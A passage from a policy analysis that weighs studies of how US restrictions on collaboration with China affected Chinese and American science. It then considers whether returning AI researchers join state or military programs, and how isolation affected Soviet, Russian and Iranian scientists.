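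Li and Wang's estimates are considerably smaller than those of Aghion and colleagues, who attribute the difference to how Li and Wang chose their groups. Li and Wang counted scientists as exposed if they had worked with at least one American from 2010 to 2014, even if they had also worked with Europeans. Scientists in the comparison group had worked with other foreigners but with no American up to 2018. The most productive scientists tend to have partners in several countries, so most of them were in the exposed group.

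Li and Wang then matched the two groups on their output from 2015 to 2018, which can hide a loss. Suppose a typical comparison scientist publishes a strong paper every other year and a typical exposed scientist publishes one every year. Matching on recent output selects comparison scientists who happened to have several good years in a row. After 2018, their output falls back to normal. If the restrictions reduce the exposed scientists' output by the same amount, the comparison shows no effect.

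The two teams also disagree about where the Chinese scientists found new collaborators. Li and Wang found more papers with partners in China and in countries other than the United States. Aghion and colleagues found no shift toward Chinese partners and suspect that Europe gained most, though they cannot test this with their method.

### From one group of authors to the whole country

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss of American collaboration reduced China's top-journal papers by about 20 percent. Unlike the results above, this is a rough extrapolation.

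They first compared two measures of the loss among exposed researchers. When each joint paper is counted by its share of American authors, these researchers lost 0.004 top-journal papers a year. Their total output of top-journal papers fell by 0.016, four times as much. This would happen if the lost papers typically had one American among four authors and were never published because nobody took the American's place. Each lost paper would then count as a quarter of a paper in the first measure and a whole paper in the second.

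Aghion and colleagues applied the same ratio to all researchers in China. Americans' share of authorship on Chinese top-journal papers fell from 12 percent in 2017 to 7 percent in 2021. Multiplying that 5-point fall by four gives 20 percent, so they estimate that without that fall China would have published about 72,000 such papers in 2021, as many as Europe, instead of 60,000. Americans contributed to far fewer of China's ordinary papers, so the same method gives a loss of only about 4 percent of all papers.

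The directly measured loss is much smaller than 20 percent. The exposed group published about 355 fewer top-journal papers a year, around 1 percent of China's total in 2017. The true national loss must be larger, because many other Chinese scientists also had American partners. But it reaches 20 percent only if those scientists lost as much output for each lost American partner as the scientists who had relied on Americans most, and many of them probably found replacements more easily.

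A share can also fall because the total grew. If Chinese scientists published 1,000 top papers in one year and 1,700 a few years later, and the American contribution stayed at 120 papers, the American share would fall from 12 to 7 percent with no loss of joint papers. Aghion and colleagues answer that the European share held steady at 6 percent, so European partners kept pace with China's growth and Americans would presumably have done so too. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the 20 percent is expected growth in joint work that never happened, and some of that growth might not have happened anyway.

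China's output of top papers kept rising through 2021 despite the estimated loss. Aghion and colleagues call the loss a "dent in the curve" and attribute China's resilience to its large domestic research system. Supporters of restrictions can still claim a benefit, since they only need to slow China down. It is harder for them to account for what the United States lost at the same time.

### Reading less American work

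Flynn and colleagues, who also studied the fall in Chinese doctoral enrollment, found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent work at the frontier. American scientists on average cited Chinese research as much as before, although those of Chinese ethnicity cited it less.

Researchers in China who had relied on American science showed little or no decline in output as they cited less of it. According to Aghion and colleagues, Flynn's team compared Chinese authors who had cited American work with others who had cited British work and found similar trends in the two groups.

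The two teams studied different kinds of dependence, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Aghion and colleagues. A physicist in Hefei can still download Stanford papers even if she stops citing them, but if she stops writing papers with a Stanford laboratory, she loses someone who could point out a flawed experiment or lend a sample. If both results are right, personal contact with American scientists was worth more to Chinese research than their published papers, which supports the defenders' argument about tacit knowledge. The results also differ less than they seem to, because Aghion and colleagues too found only a small fall in the number of papers.

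Flynn and colleagues found much larger losses on the American side. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. If 50 in every 1,000 would normally have stopped in a given year, 55 did. An earlier version of the paper put the productivity loss at 2 to 6 percent, so the estimate depends on how they measured it. Publication records also don't show whether a scientist who stopped publishing gave up research or joined a company that keeps its work private.

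As with the fall in enrollment, Flynn and colleagues attribute most of this to the hostile atmosphere from 2016 on and less to particular rules. The effects reached people with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese given names, who were probably Chinese Americans and did not need visas. If Flynn and colleagues are right, ending a program such as the China Initiative would recover only part of the loss. Their explanation also makes their results harder to compare with those of Aghion and colleagues, who attribute the change to the 2018 measures.

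### What American scientists lost

The investigations also hurt American scientists who had worked with China, whatever their ethnicity. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed 35,140 heads of life science research groups who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 others who had foreign co-authors but none in China.

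After the NIH inquiries began, the number of biomedical papers by scientists with Chinese partners fell by about 2 percent relative to the comparison group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, with no sign of it in earlier years. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. The scientists with Chinese partners started with more than three times as many citations as the comparison group, but the result held when Jia and colleagues reweighted that group to resemble them.

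The losses extended beyond scientists under investigation. Jia and colleagues found similar effects at universities with and without publicly known cases. They also interviewed 12 scientists. NIH had suspended funding for two, one of whom had almost completely closed their laboratory. Others had done nothing wrong but thought it too risky to take federal money while working with Chinese partners, because a mistake on a form could lead to an inquiry. Some had depended on equipment in Chinese laboratories or found their best students and postdocs through Chinese colleagues. Two said their best work had been with partners in China.

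The main differences between the studies are in whom they treat as exposed and whom they compare them with:

| Study | Exposed scientists | Comparison group | Effect on the exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | In China, relied heavily on US co-authors | In China, relied heavily on European co-authors | Citations −6%; top-journal papers −9% |
| Li and Wang | In China, at least one US co-author | In China, other foreign co-authors only | Smaller losses in papers and citations |
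| Flynn and colleagues | In China, relied on US research | In China, relied on British research | Little or no fall in output |
| Flynn and colleagues | In the US, ethnically Chinese | Other scientists in the US | Output −8% to −11% |
| Jia and colleagues | In the US, life scientists with co-authors in China | In the US, life scientists with other foreign co-authors | Papers −2%; citations −10% |

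All five rows come from studies designed to isolate cause and effect, though each result depends on its comparison group. None measures a whole country's loss.

The evidence shows that China and the United States both lost, but it doesn't show which lost more. Aghion and colleagues think China did, because in 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China had American collaborators, while 99,000 in the United States had Chinese ones, and joint papers typically had more Chinese authors than American. This assumes that losses per person were about equal. If each Chinese researcher lost 6 percent and each American 10 percent, China would lose the equivalent of about 8,800 researchers' work and the United States about 9,900. Both totals are too high, because the 6 percent comes from the Chinese scientists who relied most on Americans and the 10 percent from the field that the NIH investigated.

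Jia and colleagues also compared whole fields. In fields where the investigations had hurt American scientists' citations most, the total number of papers afterward grew more slowly in both China and the United States, relative to 48 other countries. A field in which the estimated effect was 10 percentage points worse grew about 5 percent less in China and about 3 percent less in the United States. This is only an association. The hardest-hit fields also had the most joint work, and something else, such as closed borders, may have slowed them.

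These data all end in 2021, and American biomedical researchers have not collaborated more with colleagues abroad since. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* found that the share of NIH-funded papers with co-authors abroad rose from 30.1 percent in 2014 to 34.1 percent in 2018, then fell to 31.9 percent by 2023. The figures combine all foreign countries, so they don't show how much of the decline involved China.

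### What returning scientists added

Restrictions can also strengthen Chinese research if they send scientists back to China. The best evidence on what returnees add comes from *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation*, a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, which SCCEI summarized. It covers more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science.

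Over that period, the share of these papers with an author in China rose from about 4 to 27 percent. Nearly 10,000 scientists returned to China in all, more than half of them from the United States, and yearly returns had reached 1,409 by 2022. These counts are low because they include only people who publish in elite journals. A broader study, reported in Optics & Photonics News' *More Expat Chinese Scientists Are Returning to China*, counted 4,569 returns from the United States in 2017 alone.

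Ru and his co-authors first studied what happens to scientists in China who write a paper with a returnee. They chose scientists who already had co-authors outside China, so that any gain would not simply reflect a first foreign connection. The scientists' citation-based score rose by about 8 percent in the year of the first joint paper and was about 15 percent higher three years later. Returnees may bring specialized skills, foreign contacts and a sense of what leading journals accept.

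This design gives better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison, but scientists choose their co-authors. A returnee setting up a laboratory in Nanjing would look for promising local partners, some of whom would have improved anyway.

Returnees also seemed to benefit local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or with anyone abroad. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a gain of about 17 percent in the quality of these scientists' work, even after controlling for how strong the institution already was. The association was weaker across all local scientists.

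The 17 percent figure is an association, and it is too large to take at face value as the effect of one person. If each returnee raised colleagues' work by 17 percent and the gains compounded, five would more than double it. A university that wins a large government grant may hire a returnee, buy better instruments and recruit stronger local staff in the same year, and the gains from the instruments and staff would then appear in the data as the returnee's influence.

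*Bootstrapping Science* (2024) offers somewhat stronger evidence of a real effect. It used difference-in-differences to study the Young Thousand Talents program, which gave each recruit a $75,000 bonus and the chance of $154,000 to $460,000 in research money. Colleagues in the departments that hosted recruits eventually published about 0.6 more papers each. The researchers found no sign that extra resources explained this, which suggests that colleagues learned from the recruits. The recruits also worked more often with junior scientists in China.

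Ru and his co-authors found these gains mainly in chemistry and physics, with weak or no effects in the life sciences. Returning chemists did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists did worse. A chemist who moves to China because of suspicion in the United States may therefore be a larger gain for China than a biologist who moves for the same reason.

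#### Ties that returnees bring with them

Scientists who return to China are valuable partly because they keep working with American colleagues. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) found that researchers with foreign work experience accounted for more than a quarter of China's international joint papers, about twice their share of papers with no foreign co-authors. Those who had worked in the United States kept publishing mainly with Americans.

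The restrictions can therefore send scientists to China while reducing what they contribute there. An investigation may push a materials scientist to move to Beijing, where her skills help Chinese colleagues. But if her former colleagues in Michigan are afraid to write papers with her, she brings China less than an earlier returnee would have. The 15 percent gain comes partly from returnees who moved when American scientists were still willing to work with them, so it may overstate what recent returnees add.

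### Could a few hundred returnees outweigh the lost ties?

No study has measured both the loss from broken ties and the gain from returning scientists, but the published estimates allow a rough comparison. The 23,662 exposed researchers in Aghion and colleagues' study lost 6 percent of their citations, equivalent to losing about 1,420 researchers. If each researcher whom the restrictions drove to China produces as much as one of these researchers and raises the output of ten local partners by 15 percent each, each adds the equivalent of 2.5 researchers. China would then need about 570 of them to make up the loss.

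| Value of a displaced returnee's own work, in average exposed researchers | Total gain per returnee, with ten partners | Returnees needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 570 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 320 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 220 |

These totals count only people who would otherwise have stayed in America. Returns were rising steadily before 2018, as Xie and colleagues showed, and most returnees would have come anyway. In the rough check of their figures against earlier trends, the number of extra moves to China in 2021 was between zero and about 170. At 170 a year for three years, China would have gained 510 people, enough to offset the loss if each were worth at least a few ordinary researchers. If the true number of extra moves was close to zero, the gain would not offset the loss.

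The comparison leaves out Chinese researchers outside the exposed group who also lost American partners, and including them would raise the number of returnees China needed. It also leaves out benefits to colleagues who never worked with a returnee, which would lower that number. The balance changes over time as well, because a returnee can train students for decades and scientists who lost an American partner in 2019 may eventually find another good one. However, Aghion and colleagues saw no sign in the first three years that the quality of these scientists' co-authors was recovering.

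Displaced researchers were also few compared with the returnees China already had. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38 percent of papers from China in 2018. A few hundred more could matter a lot to particular laboratories, but they would change the national total only slightly. On these figures, cutting ties probably slowed Chinese science up to 2021 more than displaced researchers sped it up. This judgment covers published science as a whole, and it doesn't establish whether the American lead grew, since American scientists also lost citations.

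### How much of this applies to AI

Very little of this evidence concerns AI researchers. Ru and his co-authors covered no computer science, and Jia and colleagues studied the life sciences. Aghion and colleagues included computer scientists but used journal papers, while AI researchers publish their most important work at conferences. Their finding about American laboratory heads excludes computer science because papers in that field often list authors alphabetically.

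Losing an American co-author probably hurts an AI researcher in China less than it hurts a chemist there. AI researchers usually post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, often with code, and many companies release models that anyone can download and study. A group in Hangzhou can therefore reproduce a published method without asking the people who invented it. Good partners are also easier to find at home, since more NeurIPS authors now work in China than in the United States. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses in fields that Americans dominated, so the same restrictions should do less damage in AI today than they would have in 2018.

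Even before the restrictions, scientists at the leading AI companies were rarely free to share unpublished methods with co-authors in China, so limiting academic collaboration did not cut off much. The studies of lost co-authors therefore probably overstate what these restrictions deny China in AI. An employee who moves from one of these companies to a Chinese laboratory can bring experience that was never available through joint papers, so the studies of returnees may understate what China gains from the few people who make that move.

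A Chinese university can usually buy the instruments a returning chemist needs, but a returning AI researcher needs thousands of advanced chips, whose sale to China the United States limits. If a laboratory already has more good ideas than it has chips to test, another able researcher adds little, and the chip controls reduce the harm from driving people to China.

Scarce chips can also make returning engineers who have run large training systems in America more valuable. If a laboratory has 10,000 chips and its software keeps them doing useful work 35 percent of the time, an engineer who raises that to 45 percent adds the equivalent of about 2,900 chips, which export rules would have stopped the laboratory from buying. The improvement might never appear in papers or citation counts.

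## Whether returning researchers end up in state and military programs

The few records of where AI researchers work after returning to China show most of them at private companies and universities, although public records are likely to miss military work. A returning engineer who makes a computing cluster more efficient helps his employer, which could be an e-commerce company, a university or a missile institute, but supporters and critics of the restrictions both tend to count every returnee as a gain for the Chinese state.

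### The employers on record

Ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had returned to China by 2025. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities, which are nearly all public. Sheehan and Zhuang do not give the tenth person's employer.

| Employer | Returnees | Share of the nine known |
|---|---|---|
| Military institute | 0 | 0% |
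| State laboratory | 0 | 0% |
| Public university | 5 | 56% |
| Private firm | 4 | 44% |

More than half of the nine returnees joined public universities, and none joined state laboratories or military institutes. Whether any of them entered a state program therefore depends on whether public universities count as one. Nine people are also too few to rule out military employment among other AI returnees. Even if 28 percent of all returnees went to military institutes, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in 20.

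More recent departures follow a similar pattern. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) collects stories that readers liked, so it is not a representative sample. Most of those whose destinations it gives went to universities. Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist, left MIT for Peking University, and the AI researcher Ling Haibin left Stony Brook for Westlake University. One memory-chip expert joined a semiconductor company, and a neurobiologist went to SMART, the city-funded academy in Shenzhen where Charles Lieber works. The newspaper said common reasons for leaving were a lack of funding and a lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects.

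Another AI researcher, Guo-Jun Qi, said he "was drawn to the free-spirited atmosphere" at Westlake (Ling, *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*). Westlake relies partly on private donations, so even some Chinese professorships are hard to classify as state employment.

People in sensitive jobs are harder to find in data built from online profiles. A PLA major general heads Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing that has stepped up hiring for research on brain-computer interfaces since 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* notes that most of the lab's current employees do not seem to mention the job on recruitment sites. A returnee who joined Qiyuan might therefore look in such data like someone who had stopped doing research.

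### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, is the best-known returnee to have built a private company. He graduated first in his class at Tsinghua and finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, during which he interned at Google Brain and Meta. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) dates his first start-up, Recurrent AI, to 2016, while he was still a student.

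When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some commentators blamed American immigration policy for driving away Moonshot's Zhilin Yang. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) reports that Yang's doctoral adviser, Russ Salakhutdinov, replied that there was "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about Yang's visa and his reasons for leaving. Salakhutdinov said Yang had been determined to go back and build a start-up, but he also called the immigration system "quite intimidating and uncertain" even for the best graduates.

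Caixin Global (2026) adds that Apple's attempts to recruit Yang included a position in its China operation. He could have taken that job without an American visa, so visa trouble cannot explain why he turned it down. He thought large companies were too slow to turn AI research into products.

Back in China, Yang worked on both corporate and state-backed projects. Recurrent AI helped Huawei's cloud business build its Pangu language model in 2021. Yang also took part in Wu Dao, a large-model project at the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He had been working on Chinese models for at least two years by the time he started Moonshot in 2023, the year Sheehan and Zhuang give for his return.

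Moonshot is a private firm by any ordinary definition. Caixin Global reports that Yang owns about 51.8 percent of its domestic entity and that the company raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 from investors including Tencent and Alibaba. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that Moonshot is also a partner of Huawei, which the United States has put on its Entity List.

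A researcher's employer matters less when the company publishes its models. Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models, so Chinese military engineers could use them without hiring anyone from Moonshot. American companies can use them too, and O'Brien reported that the maker of the coding tool Cursor had based one of its main products on Kimi K2.5. But to get Moonshot's experience of training the models, an army would have to recruit Yang's staff or work closely with them.

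### Song-Chun Zhu and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Song-Chun Zhu is the leading example of an AI scientist who returned to a state program. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles in 2002, where he became an authority on computer vision. In September 2020 he moved to Peking University to head its Institute for Artificial Intelligence and help set up a separate laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

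His stated reasons were intellectual. According to Peking University's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), he had friends and collaborators at both Peking and Tsinghua but chose Peking for its strength in the humanities and social sciences. "The development of AI could not be separate from philosophical exploration," he said. BIGAI says he returned to create and lead the institute, whose mission includes finding a unified theory of AI. He doubts that models trained on huge amounts of data will ever be truly intelligent.

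These statements better explain why Zhu chose a particular university and line of research than why he left California. A new employer's announcement is also unlikely to include complaints about American investigations, so the absence of complaints proves little.

The timing of Zhu's move to China is consistent with both pressure from the United States and recruitment by China. He joined a Chinese talent program in 2010, eight years before the China Initiative, and moved in 2020, when the initiative was at its height. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that his projects had received more than $30 million in federal grants over his career, including $1.2 million from the Defense Department after he had moved. The department pointed out that many other researchers had worked on those grants.

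BIGAI is a state laboratory. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed its founding, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes a site built for a staff of 1,000 and about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. American government programs helped train several of them. BIGAI and the AI centers at Peking and Tsinghua also operate as one, so a returnee may officially be a professor at a public university but do much of his research for a state laboratory.

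There is less evidence that BIGAI does military work. Zhu told state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program of nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites in which Qian Xuesen played a leading part. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wrote to UCLA about Zhu's grants, said he had compared the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb in military importance. According to CSET, he compared strategic importance, which is a broader claim. Zhu needed the support of the officials he was addressing, so he may have made the comparison partly to win it. The comparison does not show what his staff work on.

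Zhu also seems to have brought his research agenda with him instead of receiving it from the state. CSET found that BIGAI has chosen not to build the very large language models that American companies favor. BIGAI instead tries to get machines to learn common sense from small amounts of data. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a January 2025 interview in which Zhu urged China to explore several approaches at once. BIGAI may turn out to be important, but it is not an obvious place to work for someone whose main skill is training large language models.

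### The scientists who left Los Alamos

The best-documented military cases come from weapons physics, not AI. Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identifies at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear warheads, and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 were postdocs, 49 were visiting scholars and 15 were permanent staff. At least 59 joined the Thousand Talents program or its youth branch.

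Strider found members of the group doing research on hypersonic flight, jet engines, drones, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep into the ground. The central figure is Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence who spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. He returned to China in 2005 to found Peking University's engineering college and later ran a state laboratory there. The laboratory's staff used the university's wind tunnels and described their own contributions as "invaluable in the design of hypersonic vehicles". From 2015 to 2020 Chen was president of the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, a public university that now employs at least 15 Los Alamos alumni.

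One of his first hires there was Zhao Yusheng, who had spent 18 years at Los Alamos, held a clearance for top secret nuclear information and led a project on superhard noses for warheads. A postdoc Zhao had sponsored, He Duanwei, returned to China in 2006 and filed a defense patent on a penetrating warhead the next year. Strider concludes that He "likely leveraged or replicated" American research. That is possible, but Zhao had already described the work in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, so the patent's similarity to it doesn't by itself prove that He took anything secret.

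Strider's counts of military ties are smaller than its title might suggest. Outside SUSTech, it found at least 13 returnees, 8 percent of the 162, who work for defense organizations or have done research sponsored by them. At least seven have ties to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Adding the seven, another four at an electronics laboratory with defense funding, and everyone at SUSTech would bring the total to 39, or 24 percent, if none of the groups overlapped. The true share could be higher because defense work is often secret.

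The timing matters more for the displacement argument, because all the scientists described above went back before the restrictions of 2018. Thousand Talents recruitment from Los Alamos peaked between 2013 and 2016, at about ten people a year. Strider also found at least ten visitors who had been funded by a Chinese state scholarship and were under contract to return. American suspicion isn't needed to explain why these people went home. Supporters of restrictions can fairly cite these cases to argue for limits on who enters a weapons laboratory, but the cases are poor evidence that limits send people into weapons programs.

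Strider also did not count the Chinese-born scientists from Los Alamos who stayed in the United States, so its list cannot give a return rate. The company has a commercial interest in alarming its readers because it sells analysis of this kind of risk. It promotes the study on a page titled *Los Alamos to the PRC*, where it promises to explain how organizations can protect themselves. The page describes "covert recruitment" and a "hidden network", but the study alleges nothing illegal and relies on published sources. Readers can check many of the individual careers against those sources, so the career details deserve more trust than the advertising.

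### Military research in civilian institutions

Chen's career also shows that a job title may reveal little about a researcher's military work. Peking University is one of the country's leading civilian universities, yet his laboratory there did major projects with the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA's main aerodynamics center. He Duanwei heads a physics laboratory at Sichuan University that the nuclear weapons academy helps run. Four other Los Alamos alumni work at the electronics laboratory, which got more than half of its funding from defense bodies between 2012 and 2017 and has made camouflage materials for a stealth fighter.

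One former Los Alamos staff member was a professor in America while also a Thousand Talents recruit at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of the Seven Sons. Strider reports that he received about $1.8 million from the US Army and Air Force between 2009 and 2015 and also led a 390 million yuan project for a body under China's Central Military Commission. The US-funded work and the Chinese project both concerned advanced materials. Because he held both positions at once, a return date would be a poor measure of when his skills began to help China.

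Some of the five professors in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample might do defense research that their employers' names would not reveal. But Peking University employs thousands of academics, and one turbulence laboratory does not justify counting them all as military researchers. Classifying a professor properly would require knowing who funds their projects.

Private companies raise a similar problem, because a returnee at one that supplies the PLA may never work on a military contract. Most of the PLA suppliers that Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy identified were private. Suppose 100 AI companies employ 20 returnees each, ten of the companies sell to the PLA, and a tenth of the staff at those ten work on PLA orders. Then 200 of the 2,000 returnees, or 10 percent, work for a military supplier, but only about 20, or 1 percent, do military work.

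People who never leave China may be more exposed to defense research than those who return. A Beihang graduate barred from an American doctoral program by Proclamation 10043 might stay at Beihang, where professors are more likely to have military contracts than those at an ordinary university. If that happened often, the ban would put some students in the programs it was meant to weaken.

### The state's hold on private laboratories

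Some people think the distinction between private and state employers matters little in China, because the government can get what it wants from either. A good argument for this view is that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic cited legal duties of this kind when it barred Chinese-controlled customers.

Military-civil fusion adds political pressure and money, though Kania and Laskai found that officials had trouble carrying it out. A company's duty to help when asked may let the government demand its model or data, but that does not mean the government decides what the company's researchers work on next.

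China's 2026 travel limits are a more direct form of control. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The story relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). The limits also cover founders. China had long imposed similar controls on researchers doing sensitive work and executives of state-owned companies, according to *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. New outbound investment rules, in effect since July, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad.

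The controls tightened again in September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules that let the government bar citizens from leaving if it decides they endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said officials could define such offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported later that month that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave, even for short trips.

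Under these measures, China treats leading AI engineers at private companies as assets of the state. A returnee who joins DeepSeek may find it hard to leave again, so China can retain his expertise. But restricting his travel does not give the government control over his research. The United States similarly requires licenses for some of its citizens' work in Chinese chip factories, and few people would say those citizens work for an American state program.

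Moonshot's decisions suggest that private laboratories choose their research aims largely for commercial reasons. Caixin Global reports that the company first focused on letting its chatbot handle very long texts. When DeepSeek's success in early 2025 changed what investors wanted, Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned one model and put its resources into a more ambitious one. Yang has said he wants to change the world over the next ten to twenty years. A founder's account of his motives is weak evidence, but Moonshot changed its plans after pressure from a competitor and investors, with no sign of a government order.

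The case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, fits both views. Its owners sold it to the American company Meta for $2 billion, and Beijing then made Meta undo the deal. Bloomberg's sources said the sale had added to officials' fears of losing technology and people. The government can evidently veto a private company's most important decisions, but it would not have needed to if Manus had been carrying out the government's plan.

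Tighter control could also change who is available to recruit. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese AI specialists with global ambitions might have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Some who would once have built a career in Beijing and traveled freely may now go abroad before officials consider them important enough to stop.

### The missing figures on military work

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek and Strider's list all omit the most important figure for this debate, the share of AI returnees who do military work. The first two record people's employers or institutional affiliations, but not their projects. Strider looked at projects, but only for scientists from one weapons laboratory. Its evidence has also become scarcer since October 2018, when information about the Thousand Talents program began to disappear from Chinese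 public sources, probably because of American scrutiny.

Even a reliable figure for the share of returning researchers who take military work would not show whether restrictions had increased the number who do. Suppose 100 AI researchers a year returned to China before the restrictions and 10 of them took military work, while afterwards 150 a year return and 12 take military work. The share has fallen from 10 to 8 percent, but two more researchers a year are taking military work. Those two might have done so even without the restrictions.

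To settle this question, a study would have to follow everyone who left American AI jobs before and after 2018, find out who funded their later projects, and compare them with a group the restrictions did not affect. Employers and career dates are often public, but the funding of secret projects is not. Outsiders may therefore be able to measure how many people the restrictions sent to China long before they can tell how many of them went to work for its military.

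## What happened to Soviet, Russian and Iranian scientists under isolation and sanctions

Western governments have more experience with isolated weapons scientists than with isolated AI researchers. After the Soviet collapse, they paid thousands of weapons scientists to do civilian work at home. More recently, they have cut off many Russian institutions and some Iranian ones from Western science. Isolated scientists may keep working for their own state, work for another state hostile to the West, move to the West, or give up science. Far more Soviet researchers gave up science than emigrated.

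### Sanctions and loyalty

Defection means leaving a state's service for that of its rival, a definition that fits Qian Xuesen only loosely, since the United States drove him out. Most research on whether outside pressure encourages defection concerns officials and business leaders. Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, in *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites*, model a ruler who decides how much power to share with his elite. A member of that elite then fights for the ruler, walks away or stages a coup. Leaving coups aside, he keeps serving as long as

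p × (β − s) > γ

Here β is what he gains by serving a regime that survives, p is the chance that it survives, s is the loss sanctions impose on those who serve it, and γ is what he would have if he left. Suppose β is 100 and p is 0.8, so serving is worth 80 to him without sanctions. If s is 40, serving is worth only 0.8 × (100 − 40) = 48. He would then leave if γ were 50 but stay if it were 20. Whether the same sanctions make a man leave can therefore depend on his alternatives.

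In this model, sanctions fall only on people who serve the regime, so an official can escape them by leaving. A Russian physicist can't escape a rule based on nationality by leaving Russia, because he still has a Russian passport. Such a rule does little to make serving Moscow less attractive, and it lowers γ by closing off jobs in the West, which gives him less reason to leave.

Sanctions rarely lead elites to press their leader to give in, according to *Why Targeted Sanctions on Elites so Often Fail* (2026), a conference paper. Earlier research attributed this to leaders compensating their supporters for losses from sanctions. The paper adds that anyone who wants to press the leader needs allies, and that approaching each potential ally is risky.

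Broad sanctions can even increase support for a government. In *Who rallies round the flag?*, Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025) used machine learning to classify nearly 2 million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers during Trump's first presidency. After comprehensive sanctions, sentiment toward the Iranian government generally improved, even among its moderate opponents. Sanctions on particular people or organizations had a milder effect. Influencers don't represent Iranians in general, let alone Iranian scientists, and some may have been careful about what they posted. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) contrast this rally effect with the older theory that hardship turns people against their rulers. The evidence for that older theory comes from comparisons between countries.

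Some Russian scientists expected a similar reaction among their colleagues. Science|Business' *Anti-war Russian scientists ambivalent over scientific sanctions against them* (2022) describes a March 2022 survey of more than 400 Russian scientists, in which opponents of the war were divided. Some accepted the end of joint projects as necessary, while others worried that it would eventually turn Russian scientists against the West. The survey was not representative, and it recorded fears from the first weeks of the war, before anyone could know the effect.

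### The Soviet collapse

Russian institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 but only 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994, according to the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996). Official figures show that slightly more than 2,000 science workers a year emigrated from Russia between 1990 and 1993, but they probably omit people who went abroad on temporary arrangements. At the Ioffe Institute, about 100 of 1,200 scientists were working abroad at any time. Even several times as many emigrants would explain only a small part of the decline. The council judged that Russian science suffered more from losing young researchers to commercial jobs at home than from emigration.

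Many of those who did leave went to the United States. The economist Ina Ganguli tracked Soviet-era scientists by the addresses on their papers. In FREE Policy Briefs (2014), she described a large increase in arrivals in the early 1990s that lasted several years.

Western governments worried most about the 10,000 to 20,000 people who had formed the core of Russian research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russia could barely pay them, and American officials feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would try to hire them. The National Academies reported a common estimate that mid-level researchers earned $100 a month. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research center, killed himself after his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months. *From Crisis to Transition* reports that he described his employees as "close to starvation".

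#### The International Science and Technology Center

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The center paid weapons scientists to do civilian research without leaving their institutes, and began funding projects in 1994. A sister center in Ukraine followed a year later. Teams proposed projects, such as new cancer drugs or safer reactors, and their own government had to approve each proposal before the funders saw it. American reviewers then checked whether the project had scientific merit and whether it could help build weapons. They usually rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons specialists.

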